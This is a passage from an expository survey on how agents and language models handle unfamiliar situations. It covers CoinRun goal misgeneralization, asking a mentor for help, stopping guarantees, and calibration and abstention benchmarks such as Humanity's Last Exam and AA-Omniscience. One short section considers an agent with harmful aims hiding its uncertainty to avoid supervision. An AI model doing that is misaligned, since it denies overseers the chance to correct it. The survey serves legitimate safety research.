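Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent could ask for help instead. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, served as the mentor. On each step, the first agent either acted alone or asked the mentor to choose the action for that step. They ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and plotted average reward (10 for the coin, 0 otherwise) against the share of steps on which the agent asked. The plot works like an accuracy-rejection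 curve, with requests for help in place of refusals.

Five methods used the agent's probabilities or logits for its next action to determine when it should ask for help. For example, one had the agent ask when its highest probability fell below a threshold. All five did better than never asking, and their results were about equal. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely asked when it came to the coin.

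The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the values they recorded in training, so a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask for help on 20% of training steps. In the test levels, it also asked on close to 20% of steps. So overall, the agent was about as confident when the coin was in the wrong place as it had been in training.

They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. It barely beat the five other methods when it used the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but it did better with the agent's internal representation of the image. Asking for help at random, with the same probability on every step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the other five methods. Random requests probably helped because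 some of them came before the agent had passed the coin.

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for deciding when to ask for help on the test levels themselves, which a real developer usually could not do. Both did far better than all the other methods and also beat the mentor alone. The policy that used the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that used only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.

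The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin. Langosco and colleagues had similarly found that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to their agent's estimates of future reward. The training that gave the agent the wrong goal also removed information about the coin from its representation, so a method that relies on that representation cannot detect that the coin has moved.

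### Handing over for the rest of the level

Plaut also reports a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in which a request hands control to the mentor for the rest of the level. Their random baseline decides only once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. If it asks with probability p, its average return is

(1 − p) · (return of the agent alone) + p · (return of the mentor alone)

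This baseline is a straight line between never asking and always asking. To beat it, a method has to ask in the levels where help makes a difference. Average returns ran from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the methods had little room to differ.

| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How long help lasts | One step | The rest of the level |
| Random baseline | May ask at every step | May ask only at the start |
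| Asking when the top probability is low | Worse than the baseline | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | About equal to the baseline | No better than the baseline |
| Ensemble | Not tested | No better than the baseline |
| Asking at random at every step | The baseline itself | One of the two best methods |

The longer handover probably explains why the top probability did better. One step of help at the wall achieves little because the agent then goes back to running right, while a mentor who keeps control can return for the coin.

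In what Czempin and colleagues call the heuristic, the agent asks for help with a fixed probability q at each step. This works as a loose time limit, because the chance that the agent has asked by step t is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. With q = 0.2%, an agent that gets the coin after 50 steps has a 9.5% chance of having asked, while one that spends all 1,000 steps without getting it has an 86% chance. The agent therefore mostly completes successful levels alone and asks the mentor when it is stuck.

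Plaut suggests that the anomaly detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test such methods. Ensembles may have failed for another reason. They usually measure uncertainty by how much separately trained networks disagree, but Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goal across several training runs. If all the networks in an ensemble have learned to run right, they will agree even as they pass the coin.

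The heuristic works in CoinRun because the wrong goal is harmless, so the agent loses nothing by waiting at the wall. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wall kills the character. If the agent got there in 100 steps, the rule above would have called the mentor in time in only 18% of levels.

In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit several places in the right order, with a penalty for each wrong visit. It learned the wrong goal of following a partner that knew the order. The agent then met a partner that took the worst possible order. Following this partner brings penalties from the start, so the agent would collect more of them if it waited before asking for help.

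Results were also weak outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on the agent's action probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. Policies trained with access to the test tasks and the expert did much better than the best ordinary method in ten environments, so better rules for asking exist. The comparison leaves out environments where the researchers could not simulate the test conditions well enough to choose between candidate policies.

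### Plaut's case for caution

Plaut argues that many safety failures happen because AI systems generalize wrongly after a distribution shift, and that some shifts raise questions the training data cannot answer. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops now finds a vase in the way. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the robot needs information from outside that data.

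Constant supervision could provide that information, but assigning a person to every agent is impractical, and people may react too slowly to check each action. An AI supervisor could also generalize wrongly. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognize unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives, for example by doing nothing.

CoinRun also provides the best evidence for the alternative, broader training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. Similarly, adding vases to the robot's training would show it what to do about them. Broader training removes the ambiguity without taking up a mentor's time.

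Plaut accepts that more diverse training probably helps, but argues that nobody can include every situation an agent will meet, especially situations that don't yet exist. The 2% result is consistent with this, because the researchers already knew that the coin would move. Even knowing what will change may not be enough if the training examples vary too little. When Langosco and colleagues placed the goal in a maze game at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

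His argument shows why agents need to detect unfamiliar situations, but not that they can. The CoinRun detectors worked poorly on a change that a person would notice at once, and adding a few altered levels to training largely fixed the problem. The evidence favors broader training for changes that developers can foresee. Detection may be the only option for changes they can't foresee, but it is still unreliable.

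### The cost of asking and the risk of dishonest agents

One objection is that mentors could not keep up if each had to help very many agents. Plaut replies that, at least in high-stakes settings, nobody should deploy agents that people cannot partly supervise. He recognises that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them anyway, so he also studies caution without a mentor.

An agent with harmful aims might also hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut agrees that this is likely, but he intends asking for help to be part of how developers train an agent, not a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment. An agent uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it achieve that objective. This reply holds only if developers can build such an agent, and ordinary training did not produce one in CoinRun.

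Plaut and his co-authors proved that asking for help can work in principle, even when mistakes are irreparable. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method but asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations. Over time, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and that what it learned in one situation applies to similar ones. The CoinRun agents lacked a useful measure of similarity because their internal representations left out the coin.

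In a related theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026), the agent has a safe fallback that always earns zero reward instead of a mentor. The agent acts in situations close to familiar ones, gradually learns where its policy works, and uses the fallback when a situation is too unfamiliar. In the long run, its average reward approaches that of the best policy. This guarantee requires rewards to change gradually as situations become less familiar, so that a slightly less familiar situation cannot be disastrous without warning.

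### Guaranteed stopping in a sequence of actions

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend PQ learning, the kind of guarantee that Rejectron provides, to agents that imitate an expert. The learner receives recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment. From the test environment, it receives only the situations the expert passed through. Dashcam videos are similar, because they show where a driver went but not the steering commands. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop, which must meet two requirements:

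- In the training environment, the agent stops before the end of a run with probability at most ε.
- In the test environment, the agent's expected cost before stopping is at most ε more than the expert's cost up to the same stopping rule.

The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses a base policy that matches every recorded action and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also match. The agent follows the base policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. In CoinRun, "run to the right" and "get the coin" both match the training recordings. If one is the base policy and the other is a validator, the agent finishes the training levels normally but stops when the coin is misplaced and the two policies would act differently.

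The expert's policy is one of those that match the recordings, but the recordings do not determine which one, so the validators have to stop the agent in time whichever it is. Suppose we draw K validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over matching policies. On any test recording, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the base policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), because each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be first. With 19 validators, that is 5%. A standard theorem about two-player games shows that some way of drawing validators keeps the average failure rate at or below 1/(K + 1) against every possible challenger.

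Running Rejectron separately at each step would also give a guarantee, but the number of recordings it needs grows with the square of the number of steps. The number SeqRejectron needs does not grow with the length of a run, as long as the total cost of a run has a fixed limit and the policy uses the same rule at every step. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, a million recordings from each environment, and a tolerance of 0.05. Then, with 95% confidence, the agent stops in at most 0.8% of training runs, and its excess cost in the test environment is at most about 8% of the largest possible cost.

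These figures assume that the candidate policies include the expert's and that none of them involves randomness. Goel and colleagues also give weaker guarantees without these assumptions. For policies that involve randomness, they prove that the number of labelled recordings must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, so halving ε requires at least eight times as many recordings.

The basic guarantee covers harm only until the agent stops, so it allows an agent driving a car to stop acting just as the car enters a skid. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the expert takes over, and count the harm over the whole run. This version limits the harm from handing over too late, but the CoinRun heuristic does not.

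There is no general limit on how often the agent stops in the test environment. A limit exists when the shift is small, but it includes an extra penalty because the agent's own actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations. The method also needs recordings of an expert already working in the test environment, so it cannot prepare an agent for an environment that no expert has worked in.

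## Language models that answer or say they do not know

A language model can decline to answer a question, much as the CoinRun agent could ask its mentor for help, but it is harder to tell whether the question differs from the training data. Langosco and colleagues knew where the coin had been in training, so they knew exactly what had changed in the test levels. A large language model learns first from a vast collection of text, then from examples and feedback that make it a useful assistant. Most developers do not publish these data, so outsiders cannot compare a new question with them.

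Many of the methods in the earlier sections can't be used when a language model's training data is secret. Researchers can't weight calibration examples by Q(x)/P(x) without access to P, and Rejectron needs the training examples themselves. Researchers therefore rarely measure distribution shift for language models. They usually test whether a model expresses doubt on the questions it gets wrong, and treat that doubt as a proxy for unfamiliarity.

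It is rarely possible to tell from an error alone what caused it, even when the error is clear. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Such questions may be rare in its training data, which would make this a distribution shift. But DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering and counts letters reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the error is due more to the model than to the question.

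### Accuracy and stated confidence on hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and states how confident it is, and a second model compares the answer with the key. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and prints a calibration error beside it:

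RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

The symbols mean the same as in the expected calibration error. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight, so this error is never smaller than the expected calibration error. The table shows four models from Scale's results of 1 May 2026, which the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
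|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 0.38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 0.47 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, but its calibration was slightly worse. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro were about equally accurate, given a margin of error of about two points on each score, but Gemini's calibration error was much larger.

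The top of the leaderboard changed later in 2026, but higher accuracy still did not mean better calibration. The first-placed model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 0.39, while the second had 46.5% and 0.20. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the second model's mean confidence was at most 66.5%. By the same calculation, the mean confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had nearly the same accuracy, could have been as high as 97%.

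Across the whole list, more accurate models tend to be better calibrated. Every model with an accuracy below 10% has a calibration error of at least 0.69. This relationship is partly arithmetic, as it was for the base-rate forecaster, because an overconfident model's calibration error shrinks as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same.

The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. Human reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had failed on it, and only 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met that condition. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. On a test made only of the 200 questions it got wrong, its accuracy would be 0% and its calibration error would be 0.80. So the calibration errors above 0.80 that Scale Labs first reported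 don't show that models were as overconfident on ordinary questions. This effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used to filter the questions.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, since a model's confident, correct answers can be marked wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain a version that they update with corrections.

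### Wrong answers where the model could have declined

The company Artificial Analysis tests factual recall with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Here a model may decline to answer. Its accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

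So the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A third number, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Two models can have the same accuracy but different hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly, and GPT-5 about 49%.

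Two leading models rank differently by accuracy and by net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised test of October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in the table are calculated from the definitions of the measures and are approximate.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
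|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 586 |
| Wrong | 220 | 46 |
| Partial or not attempted | 100 | 368 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives 94 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 174 more wrong ones. It may suit someone who can easily check every answer, but anyone who will act on the answers unchecked has good reason to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

The hallucination rate should be read alongside accuracy. A model that always declines has a rate of 0% because it makes no false claims, but it is as useless as the classifier that refuses every input. In an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also make good models look bad. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 10% correctly, answers 45% wrongly and declines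 45% has a rate of only 50%, although it makes four and a half times as many false claims.

A model that refuses every question gets a net score of zero. This was a strong result when the benchmark first appeared, because only three leading models scored higher.

### False answers without a distribution shift

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text. They prove that this leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors and every question comes from P, so unfamiliar questions cannot fully explain false answers.

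Their proof turns the model into a classifier of statements. Half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random from a set of |E| possible errors. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's own rate of errors is then at least

err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err_valid is the share of statements the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under the training distribution.

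For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern reveals a birthday that the text omits, so the classifier cannot distinguish the true date from the others. If δ is also small, the bound implies that the model must often produce wrong dates.

How often a pretrained model gets facts wrong depends on how many of them appear only once in its training text. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times.

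Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but δ depends on how often the model produces different texts, not on its stated confidence. A model that declined every question about an obscure birthday would have a large δ, because such replies would be far more common in its output than in the training text. It could then make no errors without contradicting the theorem, and its stated confidence could still be calibrated. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

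### Scores that reward guessing

The second stage of training should teach models to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

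Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining to answer. One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also measures calibration error, but this does not affect the ranking. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, can give partial credit for declining, though possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite containing false claims.

They propose adding a required confidence t to each question's instructions. A correct answer still earns 1 point and declining earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

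p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a required confidence of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At p = 60%, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 75% answering and declining both earn 0, and at 90% answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

The table applies different penalties to the October 2026 results for the two models above, in points per 100 questions.

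| Cost of a wrong answer | Required confidence | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads only when errors carry little or no penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since neither model was told about the larger penalties and either might have declined more often if it had been. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the question to state the penalty, so that the same model can do well at every penalty level instead of having to suit one trade-off between answering and declining. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing correct and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

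### Four models that knew the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

Researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple error check. The model answers the question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. Without a stated penalty, this method reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

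The researchers then told the models how much credit they would get for declining, which is equivalent to stating a penalty for errors. For example, a 75% credit for declining gives the same incentives as a 3-point penalty for an error. The models declined more often as the required confidence rose, and the two-answer method now beat the ordinary answers for every model and every penalty. It did so at a penalty of zero only because the researchers changed the method there, so that the model chose the better of its two answers after a disagreement instead of declining.

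Without the two-answer method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have scored higher by always declining. Stating the penalty made the models decline more often, but still not often enough.

### Objections to changing the scores

As those negative scores suggest, the rule "answer only above 75%" helps only a model that can already tell a 60% chance from a 90% one. Kalai and colleagues present stated penalties as a way to detect overconfidence and reward methods that reduce it, such as the two-answer method. Developers then have a reason to improve uncertainty estimates, but they still have to find out how.

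The papers also do not establish how much current grading has contributed to the errors of existing models. They show that most benchmarks reward guessing, and they argue that developers use those benchmarks to choose data, designs and finished models. But they report no experiment that compares otherwise identical models, one trained under grading that rewards guessing and the other under grading that does not. The SimpleQA experiment shows only that grading can change which method scores best.

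Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not stop models from guessing, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

The researchers accept that any fixed penalty is arbitrary, because a test cannot know every use and some errors do more harm than others. A false capacity limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than a false expansion of an acronym. They argue that even a randomly chosen penalty is fair if the question states it. They also acknowledge that three categories (right, wrong and declined) treat all errors as equally serious, so a biography with one false date and another with ten false claims both count as wrong. The categories also miss misunderstandings, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines but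 the model answers about mobiles.

Declining to answer also limits the range of what a model can do. To show that a model need not make errors, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but few people would use it as an assistant. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

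### Questions with no answer

A model should decline to answer some questions however much it knows. If a problem gives the number of apples Anna gave away but not how many she had, even a model with perfect arithmetic cannot work out how many are left. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include such questions. The questions lack necessary details, rest on a false premise, concern something nobody knows, depend on opinion or need more recent information than the model has.

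Larger models were little better at declining to answer. Further training for reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, made models worse at declining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. This training aims to raise accuracy on problems that have answers, so it can improve accuracy while making models worse at declining. Careful instructions in the prompt led models to decline more often, but the researchers do not think this fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

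### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training for reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, so it has the same bias towards guessing as right-or-wrong tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

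If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 75% chance of being correct, stating 75% gives an average reward of 0.5625, while stating 100% gives 0.50.

Calibration alone would not be enough, because a model could deliberately give wrong answers with 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. The first term of the reward prevents this, because such a model earns 0, while a model that correctly states its probability p of being right earns p² on average, which increases with p. The best policy under this reward is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be correct and to report honestly how likely that is.

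In the experiments, the new reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of tasks used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. These results are more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than their own comparison of scores, because here the researchers changed the training reward itself. They also show that calibration can improve on unfamiliar tasks while accuracy stays about the same.

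### Calibration after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a narrower task using a smaller dataset. Because researchers choose this dataset, they can create a known shift by testing the model on different data. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions of the same kind, and on two other sets, SciQ and CommonsenseQA.

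They had noticed that calibration is best early in fine-tuning. As training continues, accuracy rises only a little, but the model becomes highly confident even on questions where it was uncertain before. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from the early stage, using held-out questions to choose when, and trains the final model to stay close to it. The training loss is

L = L_CE + α · L_early + β · L_proto

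L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, and α and β are weights that the researchers recommend setting between 0.1 and 0.3. L_early penalises differences between the current probabilities p_k and those of the early copy, e_k:

L_early = Σ_k e_k · ln(e_k / p_k)

averaged over the training questions. Suppose there are two options and the early copy gave 70% to the first. The penalty is 0.006 if the current model gives it 75%, but 0.78 if the model gives it 99%.

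To compute L_proto, the method averages the early copy's internal representations of each class's training examples, giving more weight to those the copy classified confidently. It then compares each example with these averages. An example that lies between two classes gets more even target probabilities, so the loss discourages high confidence on it.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with EUA-Cal. The first row shows questions from the same dataset as the training questions.

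| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 92.2% | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 77.6% | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 73.1% | 0.254 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal at least halved the calibration error on CommonsenseQA and SciQ and nearly halved it on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge, more than the variation between training runs would explain. On the other two shifted sets, it changed by about as much as it varies between runs.

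The ordinary model's confidence also changed little under the shift. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA. That is a fall of two points, while accuracy fell by 21. With EUA-Cal, mean confidence fell from about 94% to 86%, which is a better warning but still less than half of the loss in accuracy.

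IB-EDL, another method in the comparison, limits how much evidence a model can accumulate for an answer. On ARC-Challenge, it reduced the calibration error to 0.111 and kept accuracy at 79.8%. A developer could therefore get most of EUA-Cal's improvement in calibration on this benchmark without losing accuracy.

Xie and colleagues know how the test questions differ from their fine-tuning data, but not how those questions differ from Llama3-8B's pretraining data. All four question sets are public and older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included some of the "shifted" questions and their answers.
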